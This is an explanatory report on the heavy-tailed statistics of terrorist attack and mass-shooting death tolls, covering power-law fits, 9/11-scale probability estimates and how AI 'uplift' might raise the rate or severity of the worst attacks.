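# Heavy-Tailed Attack Severity and the Effect of AI Assistance on the Worst Attacks

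## Heavy tails, attack severity and uplift: the basic ideas

The severity of an attack is the number of people it kills. Most terrorist attacks and mass killings kill few people or none, and a small number account for a large share of all the deaths. Statisticians call this pattern a heavy tail, meaning that very large events are far more common than they would be under a bell curve or a steady exponential decline.

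Help from a chatbot could lead to more attacks, deadlier attacks, or both. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes the first possibility. It says AI can lower the expertise an attack requires, "allowing more actors to cause harm". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for common danger thresholds across AI companies, uses a broader model in which AI can raise the number of attempts, the chance that an attempt succeeds, the harm from each success, or some combination.

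The effect of more attacks depends on the shape of the severity distribution. If severity were distributed like human height, bunched around a typical value, twice as many attacks would cause about twice as many deaths, and the worst attack would look much like the rest. With a heavy tail, each extra attack could be one that kills more people than hundreds of others combined, so it is hard to separate the effect of more attacks from the effect of deadlier ones.

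Deaths per attack vary far more than heights do. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, counted 9,101 fatal terrorist attacks between 1968 and mid-2006. The average was 4.35 deaths and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, was 31.58. The deadliest attack killed 2,749 people, about 87 standard deviations above the average, which would almost never happen under a bell curve. They also note that if American heights had a heavy, power-law tail and roughly their current average, some 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

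### Density, exceedance, threshold and exponent

Probability density measures how concentrated events are around each size. The density at x times the width of a narrow band around x is the chance that an event falls in that band. In a power law, the density at x is proportional to x to the power of minus alpha, where alpha is the tail exponent. The smaller alpha is, the more common extreme events are.

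No power law can hold down to zero, because the density would grow without limit. Researchers therefore fit it only above some severity, called the tail threshold or x-min. Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, choose the threshold that minimizes the largest gap between the fitted curve and the data. The gap widens if the threshold is so low that it includes small attacks that don't follow the pattern, or so high that it discards good data. The resulting exponent describes only the attacks above the threshold.

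For questions about catastrophe the density is less useful than the exceedance probability, which is the chance that an event is at least as large as x. Newman, in *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, derives it by adding up the density from x upwards:

P(severity ≥ x) = (x / x-min)^(−(α − 1))

Clauset and Woodard report an alpha of 2.4 for terrorism. With that value and a threshold of ten deaths, an attack that has passed the threshold has a 4% chance of killing at least 100 people (10 to the power of −1.4) and a 0.16% chance, or about one in 630, of killing at least 1,000. Each tenfold increase in severity divides the probability by 25, whatever the starting severity.

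An exponential decline with the same threshold and the same average severity, 35 deaths, gives a 2.7% chance of at least 100 deaths, not far from the power law's 4%. But it puts the chance of at least 1,000 deaths at about one in 160 quadrillion. Someone who had only seen attacks with fewer than 100 deaths could easily choose the exponential curve wrongly, and would then conclude that an attack with 1,000 deaths was impossible.

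Even with the right family of curve, the exponent α is uncertain. Newman estimates it as 1 plus n divided by the sum of ln(x/x-min) over the n events above the threshold, with a standard error of (α − 1)/√n. With 100 attacks in the tail and an estimate of 2.4, the standard error is 0.14, so two standard errors either way gives a range of 2.12 to 2.68. The chance of an attack at least 100 times the threshold is thirteen times higher with an exponent of 2.12 than with one of 2.68.

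### The log-normal and the stretched exponential

Two other distributions are often considered as alternatives to a power law. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of severity follows a bell curve. A stretched exponential declines like an ordinary exponential, except that the severity in the exponent is raised to a power less than one, which slows the decline. *Stretched exponential distributions in Nature and Economy* fits this distribution to ten data sets and describes its tail as fatter than an exponential's but much thinner than a pure power law's.

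In a power law, each tenfold increase in severity divides the probability of an attack at least that severe by the same factor. In the log-normal and the stretched exponential, that factor grows with every step, so both eventually fall faster than any power law. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the power law is a straight line and the other two bend downwards. The bend can be very slight, and Clauset and Woodard point out that for some parameter values both alternatives approximate a power law over a finite range. Taleb (2018), in *How Much Data Do You Need?*, makes a similar point about the log-normal, which behaves like a bell curve when its spread parameter is small and looks like a power law when it is large.

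Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, drew artificial samples from a power law, a log-normal and an exponential, then tested whether each sample was compatible with a power law. With 100 observations or fewer, the test on average did not rule out a power law for any of the three distributions. Within the range of the data, it hardly matters which of two equally well-fitting curves an analyst uses. Beyond that range, where the worst possible attack lies almost by definition, Clauset and his colleagues warn that such curves can give enormously different predictions.

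### Averages from a short record

For a power law with alpha above 2, Newman gives the average as x-min times (α − 1)/(α − 2). With a threshold of 10 deaths and an alpha of 2.4, this gives the average of 35 deaths used above, although half of the attacks over the threshold kill 16 or fewer people. The average grows without limit as alpha falls towards 2, and is infinite when alpha is 2 or less. The variance, the square of the standard deviation, is infinite when alpha is 3 or less.

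A model of attack severity can have an infinite average, even though any list of real attacks has a finite one and the number of possible victims is finite. Newman explains that averages from separate records vary wildly. Most are fairly small and a few are gigantic, so the average of one record is a poor guide to the average of the next.

Terrorism has an alpha between 2 and 3, so attack severity has a finite average but no finite variance. Textbook error bars assume a stable standard deviation, which these data lack. Removing the single deadliest of the 9,101 attacks cuts the standard deviation from about 32 to about 13. The average is steadier, but in a short record it will usually be too low, because such a record will usually contain no gigantic attack, and it will jump when one occurs.

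Taleb quantifies the data this requires. (His alpha is the exponent of the exceedance probability, one less than the alpha used here, so the values below are converted.) A power law with an alpha of 4 needs 543 observations to estimate an average as precisely as 30 observations from a bell curve would. With an alpha of about 2.14, which corresponds to the popular "80/20 rule", it needs over a billion more observations than the bell curve. Terrorism's alpha of 2.4 is much closer to 2.14 than to 4.

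The size of the largest event also depends on how many events there have been. Newman shows that the expected maximum of n events grows roughly as n to the power of 1/(α − 1). Even if individual attackers don't change, at an alpha of 2.4 the worst attack is expected to be about five times as deadly when there are ten times as many attacks, and about 1.6 times as deadly when there are twice as many.

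### How much of the harm the worst attacks cause

Newman works out the share of a total that comes from its largest contributors, using wealth as the example. The same formula applies to deaths. Among attacks above the threshold, the deadliest fraction P accounts for a share of deaths equal to P to the power of (α − 2)/(α − 1).

With an alpha of 2.4, the power is 0.4/1.4, or 0.286. The deadliest 1% of attacks therefore cause 0.01 to the power of 0.286, or about 27%, of the deaths. With the threshold at ten deaths, these attacks each kill roughly 270 people or more. The deadliest 10% cause just over half of the deaths.

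The result is sensitive to the exponent, as the following values from Newman's formulas show, again for a threshold of ten deaths.

| Tail exponent (alpha) | Average severity above the threshold | Chance of at least 1,000 deaths | Share of deaths from the deadliest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 60 | 1 in 250 | 46% |
| 2.4 | 35 | 1 in 630 | 27% |
| 3.0 | 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% |

Measuring the top 1% of events' share of deaths directly from a real record tends to give a lower figure than the formula. Taleb and Douady (2014), in *On the Super-Additivity and Estimation Biases of Quantile Contributions*, simulated this for a very heavy tail, equivalent to an alpha of 2.1, where the true share of the top 1% is 66%. The measured share averaged 41% in samples of 1,000 events and only 61% even in samples of 100 million. The bias shrinks quickly as alpha rises and is weak at an alpha of 3. They advise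 estimating the exponent first and calculating the share from it. This avoids the bias but depends on the power law being the right curve.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with only the other tools available. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful uplift as the gain in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. It measures this gain by dividing the performance of people with AI by the performance of people without it. A ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it.

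This differs from most safety testing in having a comparison group. Getting a model to produce dangerous information doesn't show whether a determined person could have found the same information with a search engine. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want the group without AI to keep web search and ordinary documentation, since removing these would make the AI look more useful than it is. They also want a third group in which the AI does the task alone, to check whether the people using AI contribute anything or just pass on the model's output.

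The ratio becomes infinite when people without AI cannot do the task at all, because the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the system has turned someone who was incapable of the task into a possible threat. An uplift ratio also means little without its baseline. A fivefold improvement raises a one-in-a-million chance of success to only five in a million, but it raises a one-in-ten chance to one in two.

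### Expected harm

Anterola and colleagues combine the pieces in one expression. With severity as the measure of harm, it reads:

expected harm per year = attempt rate × success rate × severity

The attempt rate is the number of serious attempts per year. The success rate is the share of those attempts that reach a stated outcome, here killing people. Severity is averaged over successful attacks, so it has the same problems as any heavy-tailed average. The factors are also not independent. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) expresses uplift as the probability of success with AI divided by the probability without it, and notes that a better chance of success may also attract more attackers.

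Expected harm is a convenient single number, and for heavy-tailed risks it leaves out too much. Consider two invented threats:

- Frequent small attacks: 100 attempts a year × 10% success × 10 deaths = 100 expected deaths a year.
- A rare, enormous attack: one attempt every ten years × 1% success × 100,000 deaths = 100 expected deaths a year.

Over a decade, the small attacks visibly kill about 1,000 people. The enormous attack has a 1% chance of killing 100,000 people in that time and a 99% chance of killing nobody, so an analyst with ten years of records would most likely estimate its severity as zero.

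Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, objected to defining risk as "probability times consequence" because it equates a rare disaster with a frequent small loss, "clearly not the same thing at all". *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, explains that an insurer must hold far more capital against a more variable risk, even if the expected loss is the same. If the tail is heavy enough, selling more policies adds exposure to catastrophe faster than it adds premiums to pay for one. Kaplan and Garrick proposed describing a risk by a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. For attacks, this is the exceedance curve.

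## Terrorist attacks since 1968 and the odds of another 9/11

Most of what researchers know about the severity of terrorist attacks comes from two databases. The older one, usually called RAND-MIPT, began as a RAND Corporation chronology of attacks since 1968 and passed to the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism in 1998. The other, the Global Terrorism Database (GTD), starts in 1970. START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, has maintained it since 2001 and compiles it from public reports, according to START's *Country Reports on Terrorism* page.

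Clauset and Young first reported a power law in these data in 2005, in *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*. With Gleditsch, they tested it more fully in the 2007 paper on 9,101 fatal attacks. Their best fit covered the tail of 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people and had an exponent of 2.38, with a standard error of 0.06. The gap between the curve and the data was small enough to be due to chance. They also rejected a log-normal distribution, but later work overturned that result.

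They then fitted the curve to two-year windows. The exponent stayed near 2 for the first thirty years and near 2.5 after 1998. It rose because the database's coverage changed. Before 1998 the database covered mainly international attacks, in which attacker and target come from different countries, and these tend to have a heavier tail than domestic ones.

Knowing where attacks happen was little help in predicting how deadly they are. Clauset and colleagues adapted an existing statistical model of which countries suffer attacks, based on factors such as income, type of government and past attacks, to predict deaths. Its highest prediction for any attack in the sample was under 10 deaths.

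### The chance of an attack as deadly as 9/11

Clauset and Woodard estimated how likely an attack on the scale of 9/11 had been between 1968 and 2007. They defined this as an attack with at least 2,749 deaths, the toll in New York. Their RAND-MIPT data included 13,274 deadly attacks, of which 994 killed at least ten people. They removed the New York attack before fitting the data; including it would have raised the estimated probability. The deadliest remaining attack was a coordinated truck bombing in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007, which killed about 500 people. The calculation therefore extends the fitted curve to more than five times the largest severity in the remaining data.

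A rough estimate uses a power law with an exponent of 2.4, starting at ten deaths. An attack that kills at least ten people then has a (2,749/10)^−1.4 chance, or about one in 2,600, of killing at least 2,749. The chance that at least one of 994 such attacks does so is 32%. Starting the power law at one death lowers the estimate to 18%, but that curve puts only 4.0% of deadly attacks at ten deaths or more, and the actual share was 7.5%.

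This calculation treats the exponent and the threshold as known. To allow for the uncertainty in both, Clauset and Woodard used a bootstrap, which imitates the role of chance in collecting data. They drew attacks at random from the list until they had a new list of the same length, in which some attacks appeared several times and others not at all. They then fitted a power law to the new list and calculated the chance of at least one attack with 2,749 deaths. They did this 10,000 times, averaged the results, and used the spread to get a 90% interval. They repeated the procedure with a stretched exponential and a log-normal.

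| Curve | Threshold | Chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | estimated in each round | 34.7% | 18.2–66.9% |
| Power law | fixed at 10 deaths | 29.9% | 20.3–40.5% |
| Stretched exponential | fixed at 10 deaths | 18.7% | 11.5–27.2% |
| Log-normal | fixed at 10 deaths | 11.2% | 6.3–17.2% |

The widest interval comes from uncertainty about where the tail begins. The best threshold was 9 or 10 deaths in 48% of rounds. It was 4 or 5 in another 15%, and the exponent in those rounds averaged 2.21, which means a much heavier tail.

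Clauset and Woodard had decided in advance to call an attack statistically unlikely if its probability was below about 1%. All four estimates are far above that, so they concluded that 9/11 was not an outlier.

The data do not show which curve is right. The power law, with an exponent of 2.4 ± 0.1 above ten deaths, passed a goodness-of-fit test with a p-value of 0.40, meaning that about 40% of artificial samples drawn from the fitted power law matched it no better than the real attacks did. In likelihood ratio tests, which compare how probable the data are under two curves, the log-normal fit slightly better than the power law (p = 0.78), and the power law fit slightly better than the stretched exponential (p = 0.44). Differences that small could easily be due to chance. The 2007 rejection of the log-normal therefore no longer holds, at least above ten deaths, and choosing the log-normal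 or the power law changes the estimated probability of an attack as large as 9/11 by a factor of three.

### How well the curve fits the largest attacks

The journal printed comments by several statisticians, each titled *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*. Mohler (2013) objected that the fitting method neglects the largest attacks. Clauset and Woodard choose the threshold that minimizes the largest gap between the curve and the data, measured in the probability of an attack killing at least a given number of people. For the deadliest attacks, that probability is close to zero in both, so the gap is tiny even if the curve fits badly. The method can therefore fit the end of the tail badly even when it fits the middle well.

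Mohler tested this on attacks with explosives. A power law that bends at 80 deaths, with 43 attacks beyond the bend, had a smaller maximum gap from the data than a straight one. The evidence for the bend is thin, since the improvement had a p-value of 0.07 and Mohler chose the 80-death threshold by eye. But this slight change of shape cut the estimated chance of a 9/11-sized bombing between 1968 and 2007 from 37% to about 4%.

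Clauset and Woodard replied in *Rejoinder* (2013) that flexible curves are more likely to fit chance patterns in a small sample, and that no standard method exists for comparing fits that use different thresholds and therefore different numbers of attacks. They also favoured the power law because only it had a published explanation, such as the model in Clauset (2009), *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks*, which predicts an exponent of 2.5. Their point about flexible curves is good, but the one about explanations is weaker because, by their own account, researchers were still debating which explanation, if any, was right.

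Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013) tested how often the 90% intervals contain the true probability of a catastrophe by running Clauset and Woodard's code on artificial attack records for which they knew that probability. The intervals contained it about 90% of the time in four of six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. In one of those two, they fixed the threshold at ten deaths. In the other, the code estimated the threshold, but the true distribution was only approximately a power law, and the code tended to estimate too heavy a tail. Both ways of setting the threshold can therefore produce unreliable intervals, and those in the table may well be too narrow.

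In another comment, Schoenberg (2013) proposed a tapered Pareto distribution, which follows a power law until the far tail, where it declines exponentially. It fits some earthquake records slightly better than a pure power law does. Schoenberg did not fit it to terrorism data, but thought 9/11 might be an outlier under it after all.

The power law has to taper off at some point, if only because a weapon can kill only so many people. Mohler calculated how deadly the worst of 994 attacks would be under the fitted power law. With an exponent of 2.4, there is a 5% chance that it kills at least 12,000 people and a 1% chance that it kills at least 37,000. With an exponent of 2.2, which is close to the average in the 15% of bootstrap rounds that were heavy-tailed, those death tolls rise to 37,000 and 130,000. It is hard to see how anyone could kill 37,000 people in one attack with knives or firearms,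 so the power law must stop holding for those weapons at some lower death toll. We can't tell from past attacks what that death toll is.

### The deadliest day of each half-year

Mohtadi and Murshid (2009), in *The risk of catastrophic terrorism*, instead added up the deaths for each day from 25,594 RAND-MIPT incidents, which killed 35,030 people between 1968 and the start of 2006, and kept only the deadliest day of each half-year. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, these values should roughly follow a family of curves with a shape parameter, ξ. A positive ξ means a power-law tail with an exponent of 1 + 1/ξ, while a negative ξ means there is a maximum possible value.

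When they assumed that the distribution had never changed, ξ was 0.99, which corresponds to an exponent of about 2.0, close to the point where the distribution has no finite average. But the fit was poor, because the toll on the deadliest days had grown by 6.8% a year on average. To account for this growth, they also fitted the logarithms of the tolls, and ξ was then negative. The simplest of these logarithmic fits implies a maximum of roughly 12,000 deaths in a day.

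For the same 38 years of attacks, one analysis found a tail so heavy that its average was barely finite, while the other found an upper limit on severity. Mohtadi and Murshid thought the truth lay between these two results. Across all their models, the yearly risk of a day with at least 1,000 deaths ranged from 0 to 24%, and the risk of a day with at least 10,000 deaths ranged from 0 to 6%. They called 5,000 to 10,000 deaths in a day a credible worst case.

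They also thought terrorism had become more dangerous since the late 1970s. Their data contain 33 attacks that killed more than 100 people after the 1979 siege of the Grand Mosque in Mecca: five in the 1980s, 11 in the 1990s, and 17 from 2000 to 2006. Clauset and colleagues had found stability in the same database. By their count, an attack in the upper tail occurred every 6.9 days on average from 1977 to 1997 and every 5.3 days from 1998 to 2006.

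Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure, since the expected maximum death toll rises with the number of attacks even if the severity distribution stays the same. Deadly attacks in RAND-MIPT rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006. With an exponent of 2.4, that twentyfold increase alone makes the expected maximum about 8.5 times as large. RAND-MIPT began including domestic attacks in 1998, which would have had a similar effect.

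### Clusters and eras

Clauset and Woodard treat every attack as an independent draw from one distribution that stays fixed for forty years. Gill (2013) considered this assumption plainly untrue. Home-grown terrorism in Western Europe declined dramatically after groups such as the Provisional IRA and Baader-Meinhof disappeared, while Chechen attacks became regular after the Soviet Union collapsed. Gill suspected that the bootstrap thresholds formed two clusters, one around ten deaths and one around four or five, because the data mixed different eras of terrorism.

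White (2013) used American presidents to illustrate the danger of extrapolating from past rates. Assassins killed three of the ten presidents who served between 1865 and 1901, and only one president since. A forecaster in 1864 would have expected no assassinations over the next forty years, and a forecaster in 1902 would have expected five in the twentieth century.

Attacks also cluster, somewhat like earthquakes and their aftershocks. Schoenberg noted that severities could follow a power law whether or not the attacks are independent, so clustering does not by itself undermine the curve. But the 994 severe attacks provide less information than 994 independent ones would, which is another reason to think the intervals are too narrow.

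Clauset and Woodard accepted that their assumption would fail over long periods or at a fine scale. They defended it as adequate for the whole world over decades because they considered local conflicts roughly independent, so that their peculiarities average out. That is plausible when many conflicts contribute, but less so when most attacks happen in one or two countries, as they did in Iraq and Afghanistan from the mid-2000s.

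### Weapons and international attacks

Clauset and Woodard also fitted a separate power law for each type of weapon and estimated the chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack with that type between 1968 and 2007.

| Weapon | Chance of at least one 9/11-sized attack | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives | 37.4% | 16.7–76.6% |
| Fire | 13.7% | 1.2–33.9% |
| Firearms | 11.8% | 1.5–32.0% |
| Other or unknown | 5.5% | 0–23.6% |
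| Chemical or biological | 2.3% | 0–8.5% |
| Knives | 0.9% | 0.1–2.1% |
| Any weapon | 56.4% | 33.8–83.9% |

The total of 56% is well above the 35% for all attacks, although both figures come from the same attacks. Splitting the attacks leaves small groups whose exponents are very uncertain, and the rounds that happen to give a very heavy tail probably raise the average.

The database classes 9/11 under "other" because hijacked airliners are an unconventional weapon. Mohler pointed out that if attacks in that category follow their own curve, the relevant probability estimate is about 6%, with an interval that extends to zero. That would make 9/11 look more like an outlier.

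Chemical and biological attacks contribute little because they are rare, but their severity varies enormously. Clauset and colleagues had estimated an exponent of 1.5 for these attacks from 19 events, counting injuries as well as deaths. The largest was the sarin attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 12 people. The database lists about 5,000 casualties for that attack, a figure Clauset and colleagues considered too high.

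Mohtadi and Murshid assembled a larger set of 450 chemical, biological and radiological incidents from 1950 to 2005, and also found a heavy tail. Too few of the incidents had killed anyone for them to model deaths, so they modelled casualties. They estimated the yearly risk of a day with at least 1,000 dead or injured at 28% from such weapons and 56% from conventional ones. For 10,000 casualties, the risk was higher from chemical, biological and radiological weapons, at 8% against 3%. They warned that these estimates were crude. Their approach relies on past frequencies, so it can't estimate the risk from nuclear weapons, which terrorists have never used. As they noted, it gives a forecast of zero.

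International attacks make up 12% of the RAND-MIPT data, and Clauset and Woodard estimated an exponent of 1.93 ± 0.04 for them. An exponent below 2 implies an infinite average, but 2 is within two standard errors of this estimate. Although there were few international attacks, the chance that they would include one on the scale of 9/11 was 47.5%, with an interval of 31% to 61%. Each was roughly ten times as likely as the average deadly attack to be that severe. The fit used only attacks from before 1998, so an analyst could have made the same estimate three years before 9/11.

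The result for economically developed countries is much less stable. When Clauset and Woodard selected the threshold automatically, the chance of a 9/11-sized attack in these countries was 2.8%. When they fixed it at ten deaths, the chance was 22.5%, with an interval of 4% to 50%.

### What counts as one attack

An entry in RAND-MIPT covers one target in one city on one day, so 9/11 counts as three entries. This rule matters most for the deadliest events, because a large operation usually strikes several places. Schoenberg remarked that it can be very hard to say where one attack ends and the next begins, and that some entries could equally count as battles or acts of war.

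The GTD uses a broader definition of terrorism than RAND-MIPT. Its second-deadliest attack up to 2007 was a massacre of Tutsi refugees in Rwanda in April 1994, with 1,180 reported deaths, which RAND-MIPT leaves out. When Clauset and Woodard repeated their analysis on the GTD's 38,255 deadly attacks, the best threshold was 39 deaths and the exponent was 2.91 ± 0.22, which means a lighter tail. But the bootstrap estimates of the exponent fell into two groups, one near 2.9 and a larger one near 2.4, and the average chance of a 9/11-sized attack was 53%, with an interval of 12% to 85%. The power law also failed the goodness-of-fit test on this data. Clauset and Woodard suggest that rounding may be the cause, since unusually many entries have tolls such as 20, 100 or 200.

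Both databases contain only attacks that happened. Gill objected that this leaves out plots that the attackers abandoned or the authorities stopped, and that governments sometimes have reasons to keep quiet about the plots they stopped. Clauset and Woodard agreed that their probabilities assume prevention stays at its past level.

### The forecast for 2012–2021

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of a 9/11-sized attack between 2012 and 2021, this time with 9/11 included in the data. To do this, they had to estimate how many attacks would occur. The number of attacks had varied widely, but the share of deadly attacks that killed at least ten people had stayed near 8%. They therefore kept that share and tried three attack rates: the 1998–2002 average, the 2007 rate, and five times the 2007 rate.

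| Deadly attacks per year | Power law | Stretched exponential | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ("optimistic") | 11.7% | 7.2% | 4.3% |
| 2,000 ("status quo") | 46.1% | 30.6% | 19.3% |
| 10,000 ("pessimistic") | 94.4% | 82.3% | 64.3% |

The estimated probability of another attack the size of 9/11 depends more on the attack rate than on the choice between a power law and a log-normal distribution. At 2,000 attacks a year, the power law gives 2.4 times the log-normal's probability. Raising the rate from 400 to 10,000 attacks a year multiplies the power law's probability by eight and the log-normal's by fifteen. Mohler used a model in which the attack rate drifts over time and concluded that the middle scenario, 2,000 attacks a year, was the most likely.

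The actual rate was probably higher than that. In *Overview*, START's summary of terrorism in 2014, Miller (2015) counted more than 16,800 attacks and 43,500 deaths. According to HSToday, the number of attacks then fell in each of the next five years, to nearly 8,500 in 2019, when there were 20,300 deaths. These totals include attacks that killed nobody. Between 1970 and 2007, 39% of the attacks in the GTD were deadly. If that share also held in later years, there were about 6,600 deadly attacks in 2014 and 3,300 in 2019, so the rate in those years was between the middle and high scenarios.

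The comparison is rough, because the scenarios used RAND-MIPT counts and the GTD's definition is broader. START also significantly changed its collection methods in 2012, so some of the rise may come from better counting. But even in 2019, the number of deadly attacks would have been as low as 2,000 only if fewer than a quarter of all attacks were deadly.

Iraq had more attacks than any other country in every year from 2013 to 2017 (START 2020), and it also had the deadliest ones. In June 2014 Islamic State militants killed 670 prisoners at Badush prison near Mosul. Two days later they began killing unarmed cadets from Camp Speicher in Tikrit. The *List of terrorist incidents in 2014* puts the cadets' death toll at 1,095 to 1,700. PBS, using figures that START compiled for the US State Department, still called the prison attack the deadliest as of the end of 2014. One possible reason is that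 the State Department series includes only attacks on non-combatants, whereas the GTD, according to START, requires an attack to meet just two of three criteria. Under the stricter rule, *State Terror Report* (Mallin 2015) puts the State Department's 2014 total at 13,463 attacks and 32,700 deaths, about a fifth fewer attacks and a quarter fewer deaths than in the GTD.

The figures for 2014 are also strong evidence against a fixed severity distribution with independent attacks. PBS reports 20 attacks with more than 100 deaths that year, compared with two in 2013, while the total number of attacks rose by only 35%. If the chance of an attack killing more than 100 people were the same in both years, a split this uneven would occur less than one time in a thousand.

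No single attack between 2012 and 2021 killed 2,749 or more people. The closest case was the massacre of Yazidis around Sinjar in August 2014. Estimates of the death toll run into the thousands, but the killings took place in many villages over many days, so they would count as separate attacks under a rule that limits an attack to one place and one day.

The absence of a second 9/11 is weak evidence against the power law. A decade without an attack that large is 1.5 times as likely under the log-normal as under the power law if there are 2,000 attacks a year, and about six times as likely if there are 10,000. The true rate is somewhere in between. At a rate in the middle of that range, the power law implies two or three attacks with at least 1,000 deaths in a decade. The Camp Speicher attack is consistent with both distributions.

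More recent data have added little to the worldwide estimate. Huerta, Patel and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories have fitted an extreme-value curve to GTD casualties, but only for a particular region and period. The GTD data used in Our World in Data's *Number of terrorist attacks* (2022) end in 2021, before the deadliest attack of recent years. On 7 October 2023, Hamas and its allies killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel. Counted as one attack, it was a little under half as deadly as 9/11. Under an exponent of 2.4, an attack that kills more than ten people has about a one in 800 chance of killing 1,200 or more. Under RAND-MIPT's rule, the 7 October attack would become dozens of separate entries, the largest for the Nova music festival, where the attackers killed more than 360 people.

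## Mass shootings and wars: whether other violence has the same tail

Mass public shootings are the clearest record of what lone attackers do with one familiar kind of weapon. *The Nature, Trends, Correlates, and Prevention of Mass Public Shootings in America* (Fox, 2021) counts cases in which gunfire killed at least four people, not including the attacker, in a public place within 24 hours. It excludes shootings connected to robbery, gang conflict or the drug trade. The United States had 165 such shootings between 1976 and 2020, and 161 of them had only one attacker.

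The number of mass shootings depends heavily on the definition. The Gun Violence Archive, which includes any incident in which at least four people were shot, whether or not they died, lists 2,957 from 2013 to 2020. Four or more people were killed in only 7% of them.

Most of the shootings in Fox's data barely pass the threshold. Of those up to 2012, 76% killed six people or fewer. Eight of the 165 shootings killed at least 20 people (21, 23, 23, 25, 26, 32, 49 and 60), according to the National Institute of Justice's *Advancing Understanding, and Informing Prevention of Public Mass Shootings*, a webinar in which Fox's team presented its results. These eight are about 5% of the shootings and account for about 21% of the deaths. If mass shootings followed terrorism's exponent of 2.4, the deadliest 5% would account for about 42% of the deaths. The tail of mass shootings is therefore heavy but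 looks lighter than terrorism's, though the measured share could be too low because there are so few events.

### Las Vegas against the fit

The deadliest of the eight took place on 1 October 2017, when a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel fired on the crowd at an outdoor concert. He shot nearly 500 people, and 60 died, two of them years later.

Newman's formula, applied to the eight death tolls with a threshold of 20, gives an exponent of 3.4 with a standard error of 0.9. Under that power law, the chance that at least one of eight such shootings kills 60 or more people is 45%. Leaving Las Vegas out of the fit, as Clauset and Woodard did with 9/11, raises the exponent to 4.2 and lowers the chance to 21%. That is still far above their 1% cutoff for an outlier, so the Las Vegas toll is unsurprising even under a power law fitted to the other seven shootings.

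The criminologist Grant Duwe and three colleagues, including Fox, made a fuller forecast in *Forecasting the Severity of Mass Public Shootings in the United States* (2021). They applied Clauset and Woodard's approach to 156 shootings from 1976 to 2018, with the same three kinds of tail curve and three assumptions about the future rate of shootings. With mid-range settings, they put the chance of another shooting as deadly as Las Vegas before 2040 at 35%, with a 90% interval of 8% to 72%. (Fox's report gives 30%, with the same interval.) The estimate varied widely with the choice of curve and where the tail begins.

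Duwe presented preliminary ten-year estimates in the webinar. If shootings became relatively rare, there was at least a 38% chance of one with 49 or more deaths and a 9% chance of one with 100 or more. If they became frequent, the chances were 51% and 13%. In both cases, a shooting with twice as many deaths is about five times rarer, which corresponds to an exponent of about 3.3. With terrorism's exponent, it would be only 2.7 times rarer.

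The evidence from other datasets is less clear. In *Are U.S.A. School Shootings Black Swans?*, Lewis (2023) fitted a power law to 724 school shootings since 1900 and found a slope of 1.58 for the exceedance curve, equivalent to a density exponent of 2.58. Lewis fitted a straight line to points on a logarithmic graph, which is a weak test of a power law. Lewis also concluded that school shootings have no finite average, but reached this conclusion by applying a rule for density exponents to the exceedance slope. The average is finite when the density exponent is 2.58.

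*Social media affects the timing, location, and severity of school shootings* (Garcia-Bernardo, Qi and colleagues, 2015) found heavy tails in two databases of school shootings and one of mass killings. But the sizes of 160 "active shooter" attacks recorded by the FBI did not follow a power law. The FBI counts any attack in which someone was trying to kill people in a populated area, so its list includes many failed attacks. Fox reports that in a longer version of the list, nearly half of the attacks killed one person or nobody. A curve that fits attacks with at least four deaths therefore may not fit all attempted attacks.

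The same researchers found that a school shooting raised the rate of further attacks three- to tenfold, especially in the following week. Fox's team studied mass shootings from 2000 to 2018 and found no short-term effect from news coverage. If shootings do set off others, the forecasts treat events as more independent than they are.

### Whether weapon and venue set a ceiling

A gunman can't kill more people than are within range, and has limited time before they flee or the police arrive. The Las Vegas shooting is some evidence that deaths level off even when the crowd is huge. About 12% of the people shot there died, compared with 46% across the 156 shootings in Duwe's data.

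Death tolls differ somewhat by weapon. Barnard, Wright-Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Firearm Type and Number of People Killed*, compared 184 public mass shootings from 1966 to 2023. The median toll was six deaths when the attacker had an assault weapon and five when he did not. The difference was larger among the deadliest quarter of attacks in each group, which killed at least ten people when the attacker had an assault weapon and at least seven when he did not. Fox reports that state bans on large-capacity magazines were associated with 38% fewer deaths per shooting (95% interval 12% to 57%). Both results are correlations, and attackers who plan to kill more people may choose different weapons.

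*Forecasting the future of American mass shootings with Bayesian agent-based model calibration* (Dickson, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) simulates shootings with a limit on how many people each attack can kill. Simulated attackers move around an area, may or may not find a firearm, and may come across a gathering. The number of deaths follows an exponential curve that stops at the number of people present. One version of the simulation has a single class of weapon. Another has two, and attackers with the less lethal class can kill at most about 15 people.

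The simulation with two weapon classes fitted the record best. On a standard measure of predictive fit, where higher is better, it scored −1,144, against −1,178 for the simulation with one class and −1,202 for a simple statistical model with a stretched-exponential tail. The simple model had no information about local gun dealers or population density, so part of its lower score reflects poorer predictions of where shootings happen rather than how deadly they are. Both simulations had that information, so the 34-point gap between them comes from the difference in weapon classes.

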